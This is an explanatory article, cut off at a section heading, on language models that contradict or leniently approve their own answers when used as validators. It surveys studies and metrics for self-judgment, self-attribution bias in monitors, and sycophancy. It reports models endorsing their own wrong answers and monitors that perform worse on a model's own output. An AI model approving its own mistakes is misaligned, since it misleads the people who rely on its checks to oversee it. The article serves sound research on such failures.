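# Language models that disagree with themselves when asked to judge their own answers

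## What it means for a language model to disagree with itself

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on so much text that it can answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. It can also judge whether a proposed answer to a question is right. Developers now often use one model both to answer questions and to check its answers, and they rely on the checking to catch mistakes. However, a model can contradict itself by giving an answer and then judging it wrong. It can also judge its own wrong answer to be right.

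Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, built a simple test that shows the mismatch. They took a multiple-choice question that a model had already answered correctly and told the model to change it just enough to make every listed option wrong, then add the option "none of the above". In the example from their instructions, "What is 3 + 5?", with the options 8, 9, 10 and 11, becomes "What is 3 + 15?" with the same four numbers and the new option. They then asked the model to answer its own rewritten question, and it sometimes picked one of the old options.

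The mismatch could mean either that the rewrite failed, so an old option was still right and the model was correct to pick it, or that the rewrite was sound and the model solved it incorrectly. Mancoridis and Hitzig count a mismatch in both cases. This lets them run the test without an answer key, but the score doesn't show which step went wrong.

### Why the two outputs can come apart

A language model receives text, called a prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Each prompt therefore has its own probability distribution over whole responses. "What is 7 + 8?" and "7 + 8 = 15, true or false?" concern the same fact, but they are different prompts, so the model computes a separate distribution for each.

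Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) report in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered the first of these with "15" and the second with "False". Their names for the two roles are still used. The generator is the model when it produces an answer, and the validator is the same model when it judges whether a given answer is acceptable. Generator-validator consistency is how far the validator's verdicts agree with the generator's answers. The sum is now a dated example, but Mancoridis and Hitzig still found mismatches on harder material in models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

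Ordinary training does not rule such mismatches out. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out the standard objectives. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise

Σ log p_θ(y | x),

where x is a prompt, y is the desired response, and the sum runs over all the examples. Every term concerns a single prompt. Reinforcement learning replaces the desired response with a reward, but the reward again scores one response to one prompt. Neither objective has a term that compares the response to "answer this" with the response to "is this answer right?". If a model gets the sum right and the true-or-false question wrong, training corrects the second error only when the data happen to include that question or something close to it.

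Both roles run on the same parameters, so training on one will usually shift the other. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency can emerge at scale if the data are regular, the model is flexible enough and the examples are broad enough. They have reason to stress the gap because they argue for a remedy, training on relations between responses. But this part of their case depends only on the textbook objectives.

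The phrase "disagree with itself" can also mislead by suggesting that the model has one settled belief and reports it in two ways. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the relation that the two roles would obey in an ideal reasoner, but note that language models have no such internally consistent belief. An experimenter observes only two prompts and the model's output for each.

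### Whose text the validator is reading

Chat models receive their input as a list of messages, or turns, each labeled with its source. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, a user turn holds input from a person or any other data that someone wants to give the model, and an assistant turn holds text that came from the model. But the application sets these labels, and developers may send "assistant" turns that the model never wrote.

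A validator can therefore be given the same answer in either of two places. If the user asks "is that right?" as a follow-up, the answer is in an earlier assistant turn. The user can also paste the answer into a user turn in a fresh context, which is a new conversation that contains the text to be judged but not the exchange that produced it.

A text can appear in an assistant turn or a user turn regardless of who wrote it. Judging is on-policy when the model itself generated the text and off-policy when the text came from another source. An experimenter can put code from another source into an assistant turn, which makes it look like the model's own work, or put the model's own code into a user turn without marking its origin. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) vary the text's placement and its source independently. They warn that developers often test a monitor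 on a fixed set of other people's examples and then deploy it on the model's own output, where it may perform worse.

### Four failures that look alike

Writers on the subject use the word "inconsistent" in at least four senses, and evidence that a model is inconsistent in one sense is weak evidence that it is inconsistent in the others.

A model may reject its own answer, as in the ChatGPT sum and the none-of-the-above question. If the task has a definite answer, at least one of the two outputs must be wrong, but not necessarily the first. In the sum, ChatGPT correctly answered 15 and then made a mistake when it checked.

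When a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it, the two outputs count as consistent, and only someone with an answer key will notice the error. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) grade solutions to problems with known answers. The models leaned towards accepting wrong solutions when these were their own or came from a model of the same family. At least two mechanisms could produce this approval. The gap in knowledge that caused the error may also keep the model from recognising it, or the model may judge a text more leniently because the conversation presents it as the model's own. Moving the text to a fresh context should reduce the leniency but would not fill the gap in knowledge.

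A model's verdict can also change when someone rewords the question, even though the answer being judged stays the same. Pres and colleagues describe this as a broken invariance, meaning that the output changes in response to a change in the input that should not affect it. Their main example is sycophancy, where a hint about the user's opinion shifts the response towards that opinion. This kind of failure can occur whether or not the model wrote the text it is judging.

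A model's judgments can also vary randomly between runs. The software usually draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so an identical prompt can yield "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models repeatedly compare the same pairs of responses on 29 tasks. Each reversed its verdict about 14% of the time on average, and on one reasoning task the rate for GPT-4.1-mini reached 56%. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that Qwen 3 gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation questions.

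Always choosing the most likely token reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs still differed with the type and number of processors and the number of requests handled together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) traces much of this to how servers group requests into batches. A different batch can change the order of the arithmetic, which can change how the results are rounded.

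Random variation sets a baseline for the other measurements. If a validator approves a certain answer in 90% of runs, two runs of the identical prompt will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). An experimenter who rewords the question between runs and sees 18% of such verdicts change has not yet found an effect of the wording. A steady verdict can also be wrong, which is why *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports the steadiness of its judges' scores separately from their agreement with human ratings.

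### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Judge A approves 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. Judge B also approves 95% of the right answers, but only 30% of the wrong ones. Since the model gave all of these answers, each approval counts as agreement and each rejection as disagreement.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved (of 800) | 760 | 760 |
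| Wrong answers approved (of 200) | 140 | 60 |
| Agreement with the generator | 90% | 82% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 82% | 90% |
| Approved answers that are right | 84% | 93% |

Validator A agrees with the generator more often than validator B, but it is the worse judge. Each mistake B catches lowers B's agreement score, and a validator could reach 100% agreement only by accepting all 200 of the generator's mistakes.

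The difference comes from how much an approval raises the odds that an answer is right. Before any check, those odds are 4 to 1. An approval multiplies them by the approval rate for right answers divided by the approval rate for wrong ones. This ratio is 95/70, or about 1.4, for A and 95/30, or about 3.2, for B. A judge whose ratio is 1 adds no information, however often it approves. Lu and colleagues measure the benefit as "verifier gain", the share of approved answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. The gain is about 4 percentage points for A and 13 for B. It is also an estimate of how much accuracy would rise if a system kept drawing new answers until the judge approved one.

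Rejections need the same care, because 40 of the 180 answers B rejects are right. If the generator gave 2,000 answers and 95% were right, the same validator would reject 95 right answers and only 70 wrong ones. As a generator improves, its validator's rejections become weaker evidence of a mistake unless the validator improves too.

Researchers often adjust agreement for chance, because guessing earns more on some tests than on others. The adjusted score is

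(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so that 0 is what guessing would give and 1 is perfect. An agreement rate of 60% becomes 0.5 on a five-option question, where a guess succeeds one time in five, but only 0.2 on a yes-or-no question. A score below 0 means that the model did worse than guessing.

After adjusting for chance agreement of one half, B still scores lower than A, at 0.64 compared with 0.80. A validator that approves everything still scores a perfect 1, because the formula removes credit for guessing but not for habitual approval. Li and colleagues designed their test to address that habit. For some tasks they randomly asked the generator for either a correct or an incorrect answer, and for others they shuffled the order of two options, so that a validator that always gave the same reply would score near 50%. But a wrong answer written on request may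 be easier to spot than one the model produced while trying to be right.

Where an answer key exists, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a better guide. It is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen good item higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. A has an AUROC of 0.625 and B has 0.825, which puts them in the right order. Khullar and colleagues apply the measure to ratings of code, where a patch counts as good if it passes the tests. AUROC depends only on ranking, so a judge that added two points to every score would keep the same AUROC but accept more bad code at any fixed pass mark.

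### Where developers rely on self-judgment

In self-critique, a model looks for faults in its own answer, usually in order to revise it, as when a coding agent reviews the patch it has just written. If it objects to sound and faulty work alike, revision will spoil good answers about as readily as it repairs bad ones. In constitutional feedback, a model judges responses against written principles, and developers use the verdicts to correct or train a model. Pres and colleagues observe that this kind of self-improvement relies on good behaviour being easier to verify than to generate. A model can't learn which responses are better from a validator that rewards them all equally, and it will learn a particular mistake if the validator rewards it. Model-as-judge, a broader practice, uses a language model in place of a person to score, compare or approve outputs, including actions that an agent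 is about to take. In that role, a validator like A would pass 70% of the errors, while its 90% agreement rate would make the system look well checked.

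## Asking a model to check what it has just produced

The most direct way to check whether a model disagrees with its own answers is to tell it to write something with a stated property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then ask the same model in a separate query whether the text has that property. Such tests need no answer key, so researchers can run them on thousands of items. But the score depends heavily on how they phrase the check and which reply they count as agreement.

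### Early tests, 2022 and 2023

The first tests used models that are now several generations old, but later tests used similar methods and had some of the same problems. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models with up to 52 billion parameters questions in trivia, arithmetic, programming, mathematical word problems and story completion. They then showed each model the question again with its own proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They recorded the probability the model assigned to "true", which they named P(True), rather than a single reply.

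Answers with a P(True) above one half were right much more often than the model's answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. The probabilities themselves were less reliable, because P(True) stayed close to 50% for typical answers when the prompt had no worked examples. Adding examples mainly brought the probabilities closer to the actual success rates, and helped less with ranking right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and word problems than for short answers.

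A model has trouble detecting its own mistakes because it already treated them as plausible when it produced them. Kadavath and colleagues found that answers from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong, whichever model classified them. When they replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and the largest model chose the new option too rarely, even with twenty examples in the prompt. Any later test that makes "none of the above" the right answer may partly measure this tendency to avoid that option.

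Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, looked for cases where a model makes a claim and rejects it elsewhere. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, designed so that a model that answered wrongly would also make a false claim that anyone could check. In the first set, they asked whether a number was prime, and every number was. In the second, they asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. In each question of the third, they listed twelve flights and asked about a route that didn't exist.

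ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered "yes" or "no" in their first token more than 95% of the time, then justified the answer. ChatGPT answered about 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 about 17%. In one case GPT-4 said 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is 9,685. Zhang and colleagues then opened a new session and asked each model about its supporting claim alone. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%, so these errors did not simply come from missing knowledge. However, every claim in the check was false, so a model that always said "no" would have scored 100%.

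The researchers called the pattern snowballing because an early error leads the model into further ones. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) later measured it in long answers from open-weight models. An unsupported claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in a larger one. The larger models still made fewer unsupported claims overall. Variation in meaning between a model's repeated answers, a common warning sign, was about 30% weaker for follow-on errors than for the first error. A system that relies on the model's own uncertainty would therefore tend to miss the follow-on errors.

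### Making automatic approval useless

Li and colleagues turned the comparison of generator and validator into a general test with six tasks:

- arithmetic with numbers of up to five digits;
- "plan arithmetic", in which the model changes one number in an expression such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 so that it reaches a new total;
- trivia questions that the model answers from memory;
- harmful questions, which call for a harmless reply;
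- "prompt prioritization", in which the model writes in keeping with an assigned persona even though the task pulls the other way;
- style transfer, such as making a sentence more humorous.

The researchers drew a random value r, either +1 or −1, for each item so that a validator could not score perfectly by approving everything. In the two arithmetic tasks and the harmful-question task, r determined whether the generator had to write a good answer or a bad one. The validator's verdict v is +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and the generator and validator are consistent when v = r. Because r is random, a validator that ignores the text matches it half the time.

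In the other three tasks, the validator chose between two texts, and r determined which one came first. This cancels a habit of picking option A but would not cancel a preference for, say, the longer text, which could also produce agreement without any judgment of humor.

GPT-4 was consistent on 75.8% of items, averaged over five tasks. This average excludes the harmful questions because the GPT models returned the same stock reply whatever the input. Since guessing would score 50%, the chance-corrected score is (0.758 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.52. GPT-4's consistency ranged from 95.3% on trivia and 94.3% on style transfer to 62.0% on plan arithmetic and 52.0% on prompt prioritization, the last of which is barely better than guessing. GPT-3.5, the weaker model, had a higher average of 79.1%.

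Li and colleagues then used the test to make training data. They collected question-and-check pairs from Alpaca-30B, an open model, discarded the inconsistent pairs and trained the model on the rest. They repeated the procedure with the improved model's output. Consistency rose from 65.1% to 85.9% after one round and 94.1% after three. Training on all the pairs left consistency at 63.4%, so the gain came from discarding the inconsistent ones.

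The filter needs no answer key, but it favors correct material when the generator and validator make different mistakes. In the trivia task, consistent answers scored 10% higher against the key than inconsistent ones. The researchers report an average improvement of 14% for the generator and 6.5% for the validator. The generator's score doubled on prompt prioritization, from 0.418 to 0.837, but barely changed on trivia.

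Consistency and accuracy did not always rise together. In the third round, the generator's accuracy on plan arithmetic fell from 62.5% to 47.5% while consistency stayed at about 97%. A smaller model, Alpaca-7B, became 21 points more consistent at style transfer, but the quality of its rewrites fell from 0.612 to 0.598. If the initial answers and checks are poor, the pairs that pass the filter can be poor too. Later methods work differently. For example, the method from Rodriguez and colleagues starts from a formal relation between the two roles' probabilities.

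### Examples and non-examples of a concept

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They named the failure to do so after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, writes lines that don't follow it, and then correctly says that they don't. Across 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, the models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time but often failed to classify, write or edit examples.

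The researchers considered two explanations. A model might have a wrong but stable idea of a concept, or it might apply conflicting ideas at different times. To distinguish between these, they ran an "incoherence" test. They told each of nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of every concept, 2,880 texts in all. They then gave each text back to the model that wrote it, in a separate query, and asked whether it was an example of the concept.

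The incoherence score is twice the share of mismatches, so 0 means no mismatches and guessing would score 1. Half the texts were meant to be non-examples, so a model that always said "yes" would also score 1. Mancoridis and colleagues give the range as 0.02 to 0.64, although the lowest overall score in their results is 0.03, for OpenAI's o3-mini. GPT-4o had the highest score, 0.64, so it contradicted its own instructions on 32% of the texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61 overall and 1.04 in game theory, where it did slightly worse than guessing.

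The researchers read these scores as evidence that models hold conflicting representations of an idea. A simpler possible explanation for the rhyme example is that the model understood the scheme, failed to follow it, and judged the result correctly. Writing a game with a specified equilibrium is also hard, even for someone who knows what an equilibrium is.

They also ran a broader test on the same nine models. Each model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them, and graded both its answers and versions of them in which it had inserted a subtle error. On the same doubled scale, the average failure rate was 0.62, compared with 0.22 for incoherence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the second-worst incoherence score but the best score on the broader test. A model's measured self-consistency therefore depends on which generate-then-check test is used.

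### Twelve tests on ten models

Mancoridis and Hitzig built a larger set of tests and ran it on ten models: four from OpenAI (GPT-4o to GPT-5.2), two each from Anthropic and Google, and one each from DeepSeek and Mistral. They drew questions from five benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, medicine, finance and workplace tasks. The model named the concept behind each question in at most three words. This produced 491 concepts and 3,951 scored instances, or about 33 for each combination of model and test.

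The twelve tests fall into three groups. Two tests alter a multiple-choice question. One is the none-of-the-above test, and in the other the model must rewrite the question so that the option just before the original answer becomes correct. For example, if London comes just before Paris, the model could change "What is the capital of France?" to "What is the capital of England?" Four "rationale" tests ask for an answer with reasoning that is sound, flawed or incomplete. Six "ontological" tests ask for examples, non-examples or properties of a concept.

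Before scoring, the researchers dropped a question if the model found no single concept in it (15% of cases) or answered the original multiple-choice question wrongly (13%). They also dropped cases where the model refused to write a bad explanation. The scores therefore describe material that each model could already handle.

The researchers adjusted each agreement rate for chance, assuming that guessing would give a rate of 1/5 on the "none of the above" test, 1/4 on the other multiple-choice test, and 1/2 on the ten yes-or-no tests. On one yes-or-no test, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote deliberately incomplete reasoning and then recognized it as incomplete only 23% of the time. Its adjusted score is (0.23 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −0.54, well below chance.

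The averages across models for the yes-or-no tests ranged from −0.08 to 0.91. In each test, "yes" counts as the consistent reply, but it can mean either that the model approves the text or that it finds the intended fault.

| Test | What the model must write | What "yes" means | Adjusted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for right reason | Right answer, sound reasoning | Approves | 0.66 |
| Right for wrong reason | Right answer, flawed reasoning | Finds the fault | 0.58 |
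| Wrong for wrong reason | Wrong answer, flawed reasoning | Finds the fault | 0.79 |
| Correct for incomplete reason | Right answer, reasoning with a gap | Finds the fault | −0.08 |
| Valid example | An example of the concept | Approves | 0.89 |
| Invalid example | A non-example | Finds the fault | 0.67 |
| List true attributes | An example and attributes it has | Approves | 0.78 |
| List wrong attributes | An example and some attributes it lacks | Finds the fault | 0.91 |
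| List true examples | Several examples | Approves | 0.60 |
| Has property | Properties the concept reliably has | Approves | 0.77 |

Models also differed widely on the same test. For invalid examples, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 1.00 and Mistral Large scored −0.44. On the none-of-the-above test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. GPT-5.2 did better on the other multiple-choice test, at 0.47, which would fit the old reluctance to choose "none of the above", but Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on it, at 0.26. The standard errors are about 0.16, so neither comparison is strong evidence.

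In one mismatch, Gemini 2.5 gave the six-yard line at a soccer stadium as an example of a concept and listed attributes such as "clearly marked" and "strategically important". When Mancoridis and Hitzig asked whether the line had all the listed attributes, the model answered no.

To check whether such results were random variation, they reran 200 instances five times each. On average, 92.3% of the runs for an instance gave its most common outcome. Fair coin flips would score about 69%, because the most common of two outcomes must appear in at least three of five runs. The results were much more stable than chance, though mismatches were less stable (87.6%) than agreements (93.3%).

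A model's verdicts can be stable and still be biased, because the same bias can recur every time. In an evaluation of 21 model judges, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two judges used in production that scored above 0.95 for repeatability but still favored responses based on their order. Repeating a check also wouldn't reveal a consistent bias toward answering "yes".

### Consistency and clinical mistakes

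Mancoridis and Hitzig next asked whether consistent models are safer. They used MedMistakes-Validated, a collection of 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes by AI systems in simulated medical conversations. For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, they calculated the share of related mistakes that the model repeated. If a mistake involved several concepts, they divided its weight among them so that it counted only once.

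They then estimated how this share Y varies with the model's accuracy A on medical exam questions and its average adjusted consistency C:

expected Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁A + β₂C)).

The coefficient on accuracy was −1.732, so models that knew more medicine repeated fewer mistakes. The coefficient on consistency was +1.116, so an increase of one standard deviation (0.21) in consistency raises the odds of repeating a mistake by about 26% (e^(1.116 × 0.21) ≈ 1.26). A model that would otherwise repeat 30% of the mistakes would repeat about 35%. The researchers call this the "consistency dilemma".

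The 440 observations provide weaker evidence than 440 independent ones would, because observations from the same model tend to be similar. When Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed only for similarity within concepts, the standard error was 0.224 and the p-value was below one in a million. When they also allowed for similarity within models, the standard error rose to 0.533 and the p-value to 0.036. The comparison includes at most ten models, since they count ten in one appendix but report in another that they had to drop Gemini 3 Pro Preview from this analysis.

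The relation also disappears within a model. After the researchers gave each model its own baseline, the coefficient fell to 0.147, with a p-value of 0.66. For example, knowing that a model is unusually consistent about seizures does not help predict whether it will make mistakes about them. Noisy measurement may explain part of this drop. The spread of the individual test scores suggests that each concept usually had only one attempt per test, and half of the model-concept pairs were based on the equivalent of 1.67 mistakes or fewer. But the result does not support the idea that consistency about a concept causes errors about it.

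Much of the association comes from one test, "correct for incomplete reason". Without it, the coefficient drops from 1.116 to 0.617, and the p-value rises to 0.236. Mancoridis and Hitzig suggest that this test resembles a common failure in triage, where a model gives sensible advice but leaves out when to seek urgent care. They say a model that writes incomplete reasoning and then endorses it may do the same with patients.

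However, a model scores high on this test by saying that its reasoning is incomplete, and low by endorsing it. If endorsing incomplete reasoning led to clinical mistakes, this test should have lowered the association, but it raised it. Models that flagged the gap more often generally repeated more mistakes. One possible explanation is that some models are better at leaving things out on request and also leave things out when they shouldn't. Another is that some models say "yes" more often.

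### Whether some models just say yes

A habit of saying "yes" raises a model's score on all ten yes-or-no tests, and the chance adjustment does not correct for this. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability q, whatever the text. Its agreement rate is q, and its adjusted score is 2q − 1. At q = 0.9 the score is 0.8, which looks like good self-consistency.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, estimates chance agreement from how often each reply occurs. If the expected reply is always "yes" and the model says "yes" in a proportion q of cases, the chance agreement is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q. The observed agreement is also q, so kappa is zero however well the model read the text. The results of such a test alone cannot separate recognition from a habit of answering "yes". Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that more work is needed to separate a tendency to respond affirmatively from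 consistency.

A tendency to say "yes" is different from a tendency to approve. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) documents a strong tendency to approve in models that checked feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. In five of Mancoridis and Hitzig's ten tests, "yes" means approval, and in the other five it means finding fault. Leniency would raise a judge's scores on five tests and lower them on the other five, so its effect should partly cancel in the average, whereas a preference for the word "yes" would raise all ten scores.

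A constant preference for "yes" or "no" cannot fully explain the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said "yes" to 39% of its lists of true attributes but to every list that was supposed to contain a wrong one. It usually rejected the list, whether that meant saying "yes" or "no". Across all models, 96% of replies were "yes" for wrong attributes and 46% for incomplete reasoning. The models evidently responded to the content, or at least to the question.

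The clinical association depends on differences between models, which a preference for "yes" could affect. Such a preference has most influence where the text leaves the model undecided. It would therefore be most visible in the incomplete-reasoning test, where replies split almost evenly, and much of the association rests on that test. GPT-4o may have this preference. It had the worst incoherence score in the 2025 study, where the expected reply was "no" half the time, but scored close to the maximum on several of the 2026 tests, where the expected reply was always "yes". The two studies used different concepts and prompts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

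Other evidence points to a bias towards answering "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, took questions about legal texts with two named options, such as "valid" and "void", and turned them into yes-or-no questions about the first option. In English, all five models tested chose the first option less often when that meant answering "yes". The number of replies equivalent to the second option rose by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model, and by 70% for GPT-4o.

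The models seem to have become less willing to accept the proposed label, whether Braun asked if they agreed or disagreed with it. He concludes instead that they favor the word "no" whatever it means, because "no" also seemed common when he asked whether they disagreed. But a "no" to that question stands for the first option, and he compared its frequency with that of the second. All five models said "no" less often than they had chosen the first option; GPT-4o said it 1,476 times but had chosen that option 2,129 times. No consistent pattern appeared in German or Polish.

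His results therefore show that the yes-or-no format shifts replies by very different amounts in different models. They don't show that models generally lean towards "yes", and GPT-4o leaned against the proposed label. But these differences alone can make some models look more self-consistent than others when "yes" is always the expected reply. The remedy is to run each check on matching texts for which the expected reply is "no", as the 2025 incoherence test did. Until someone does this with the twelve tests, a habit of saying "yes" remains a serious alternative explanation for the ranking of models and for its link with clinical mistakes.

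### Which of the two outputs is wrong

Even a balanced test leaves a basic uncertainty. Let g be the share of generated texts that really have the required property. Let a be the chance that the validator recognizes the property when it is there, and b the chance that it reports the property when it is missing. The agreement rate is then

ga + (1 − g)b.

An experimenter without an answer key sees only the total. An agreement rate of 80% could come from a generator that succeeds 80% of the time and a perfect validator (g = 0.8, a = 1, b = 0). It could also come from a perfect generator and a validator that wrongly rejects one text in five (g = 1, a = 0.8). Or the generator could fail half the time while the validator approves 90% of the correct texts and 70% of the incorrect ones (g = 0.5, a = 0.9, b = 0.7).

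The differences between these cases matter to a developer who wants to act on the check. Every text that the perfect validator rejects needs repair, whereas rejecting any of the perfect generator's texts would lead to needless changes. In the last case, a rejection is weak evidence of a failure, and the validator approves most of the texts that do fail.

Mancoridis and Hitzig used GPT-5 Pro as a strict inspector to check whether the generators had followed the formatting rules, and it passed 163 of 200 outputs. They reviewed ten of the passes and ten of the failures by hand and found that all twenty complied. But they told the inspector not to judge whether the content was right, so the audit does not show whether any of the old options correctly answered a rewritten question.

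The same doubt applies to their own example of a failure. GPT-5 was asked to give incomplete reasoning for a diagnosis of a knee disorder, and then said that the reasoning was complete. They count this as a failure to notice the gap, but GPT-5 may instead have failed to leave a gap that mattered.

Even without an answer key, if a task has a definite answer, the rate at which a model's judgments conflict with its own output sets a minimum for how often it is wrong in one role or the other. Mancoridis and colleagues describe their broader test as a lower bound for this reason. The bound leaves out errors on which both roles agree, and it does not show whether the model erred in producing the text or in judging it. To find that out, someone has to grade at least a sample of the generated texts independently.

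## Showing a model the same text as its own or as someone else's

Researchers can avoid the question of which step went wrong by supplying the text themselves. They show a model the same words twice, once in an assistant turn, as if the model had written them, and once in a user turn. Any difference in the model's responses must then come from the placement.

### One error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used this method to study why models leave their own errors uncorrected. To separate missing knowledge from a failure to use it, Tsui put the same wrong answer either in the user's message, after the question (the "external" version), or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued (the "internal" version). In Tsui's example, the question is 1 + 1 and the inserted answer is 3. The model corrects the 3 when it comes from the user but ends its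 turn without comment when the 3 is in its own reply.

If a model corrects an error in a user's message but leaves the identical error in its own reply, missing knowledge can't explain the difference. This reasoning only applies to errors the model is able to correct, so Tsui supplied the errors instead of waiting for the models to make them.

Tsui's score for the gap is

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's turn),

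where each P is the share of items on which the model reaches the right final answer. If a model corrects 80% of the errors when they are the user's and 30% when they are its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.30/0.80 = 0.625. A score of 0 means that placement makes no difference, and 1 means that the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. Since the score is a ratio, a drop from 8% to 3% also gives 0.625, so it needs to be read alongside the two rates.

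Tsui built three datasets:

- 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with an answer that is off by one or reversed;
- 1,313 school mathematics problems with worked solutions, into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake;
- 448 harder mathematics problems with faulty solutions that language models had actually produced.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that answer without reasoning at length first. For four of these models, it was 62.8% on puzzles about logical order and shuffled objects. On the shuffled objects, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 99.6% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 9.6% when the error was in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4, one of two closed models in the study, had a blind spot of 41.4%. It recovered from 99.7% of the trivial errors in user messages but only 42.7% of those in its own reply.

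But the two versions differ in more than the apparent author. In the external version, the model starts a new turn in response to a claim someone has just made, while in the internal version it is partway through a reply and nobody has asked it to check anything. Tsui acknowledges that this design can't vary the text's role and position separately, and so limits the conclusion to conversational role rather than authorship.

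### Errors the models made themselves

Tsui's revised version of August 2026 also covers natural errors by three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Tsui selected mistakes that a model had made and left uncorrected, so the success rate in the model's own turn is zero by definition and the blind-spot formula is not useful. Tsui instead moved each mistake into a user's message, and the models then corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the dataset.

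This doesn't contradict the 64.5% average, because the figures have different denominators. For the average, a model's recoveries in its own turn are compared with the errors it can correct for a user. The lower figures are shares of all the mistakes a model failed to catch, including those caused by missing knowledge. An inserted error, by contrast, is often one the model would not have made.

Tsui treats the lower figures as the minimum share of uncaught mistakes that the model knew enough to catch, because a model may also fail to use what it knows when it answers a user. The estimates are rough. One of them, based on 76 mistakes, is 5.3% plus or minus 5.1 points. Selecting only failures also creates a bias, because almost any change to the prompt might lead the model to catch a few of them. Some of the recoveries may have nothing to do with role.

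The large figure shows that where an answer is placed can stop a model from making a correction it is able to make. It doesn't measure how many errors a developer would catch by pasting a model's answers into a user turn. For these small models, doing so would expose at most about one uncaught mistake in ten.

### Why models leave errors in their own turn

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that developers use in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. People who write or rate these examples prefer polished answers, so the examples rarely show an assistant making a mistake and then correcting it. Tsui counted "correction markers", such as "wait", "however" and "hmm", in several datasets. In five ordinary instruction datasets, the median example had none, and at least 95% of examples had no more than one. Two datasets generated by reasoning models,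 which write out long reasoning before they answer, had medians of 30 and 170.

Word counts alone can't establish the cause, so Tsui also tried adding the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of errors in its own turn without "Wait" and 86.8% with it, slightly more than the 84.3% it managed with reasoning on. The model evidently already had the ability to correct these errors. But "Wait" also hints that something is wrong, and every item in these tests contained an error, so the figures don't show how often it would make a model abandon a correct answer.

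Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections. Its average blind spot fell 76.0%, from about 0.90 to 0.22. More than 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematical errors, so it probably learned a habit of correcting errors rather than more mathematics. The traces also teach step-by-step reasoning, which may account for part of the gain. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some were slightly better at correcting errors when they appeared in their own turn.

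The role of the text also affects a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In two models, Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error, then subtracted the average for external errors from the average for internal errors to get a "conversational-role direction". Shifting the activations along this direction towards the external state, while the model was processing an error in its own turn, made corrections more frequent. A random shift of the same size generally had little effect. A direction calculated from the school mathematics problems also increased corrections on the other two datasets.

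At the strongest setting, however, Llama's success on the trivial questions dropped from 48.6% to 27.3%. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must work mostly through another mechanism. The internal representation of role is therefore one cause of the blind spot, but changing it is not the only way to prompt a correction.

### When the model is told to check

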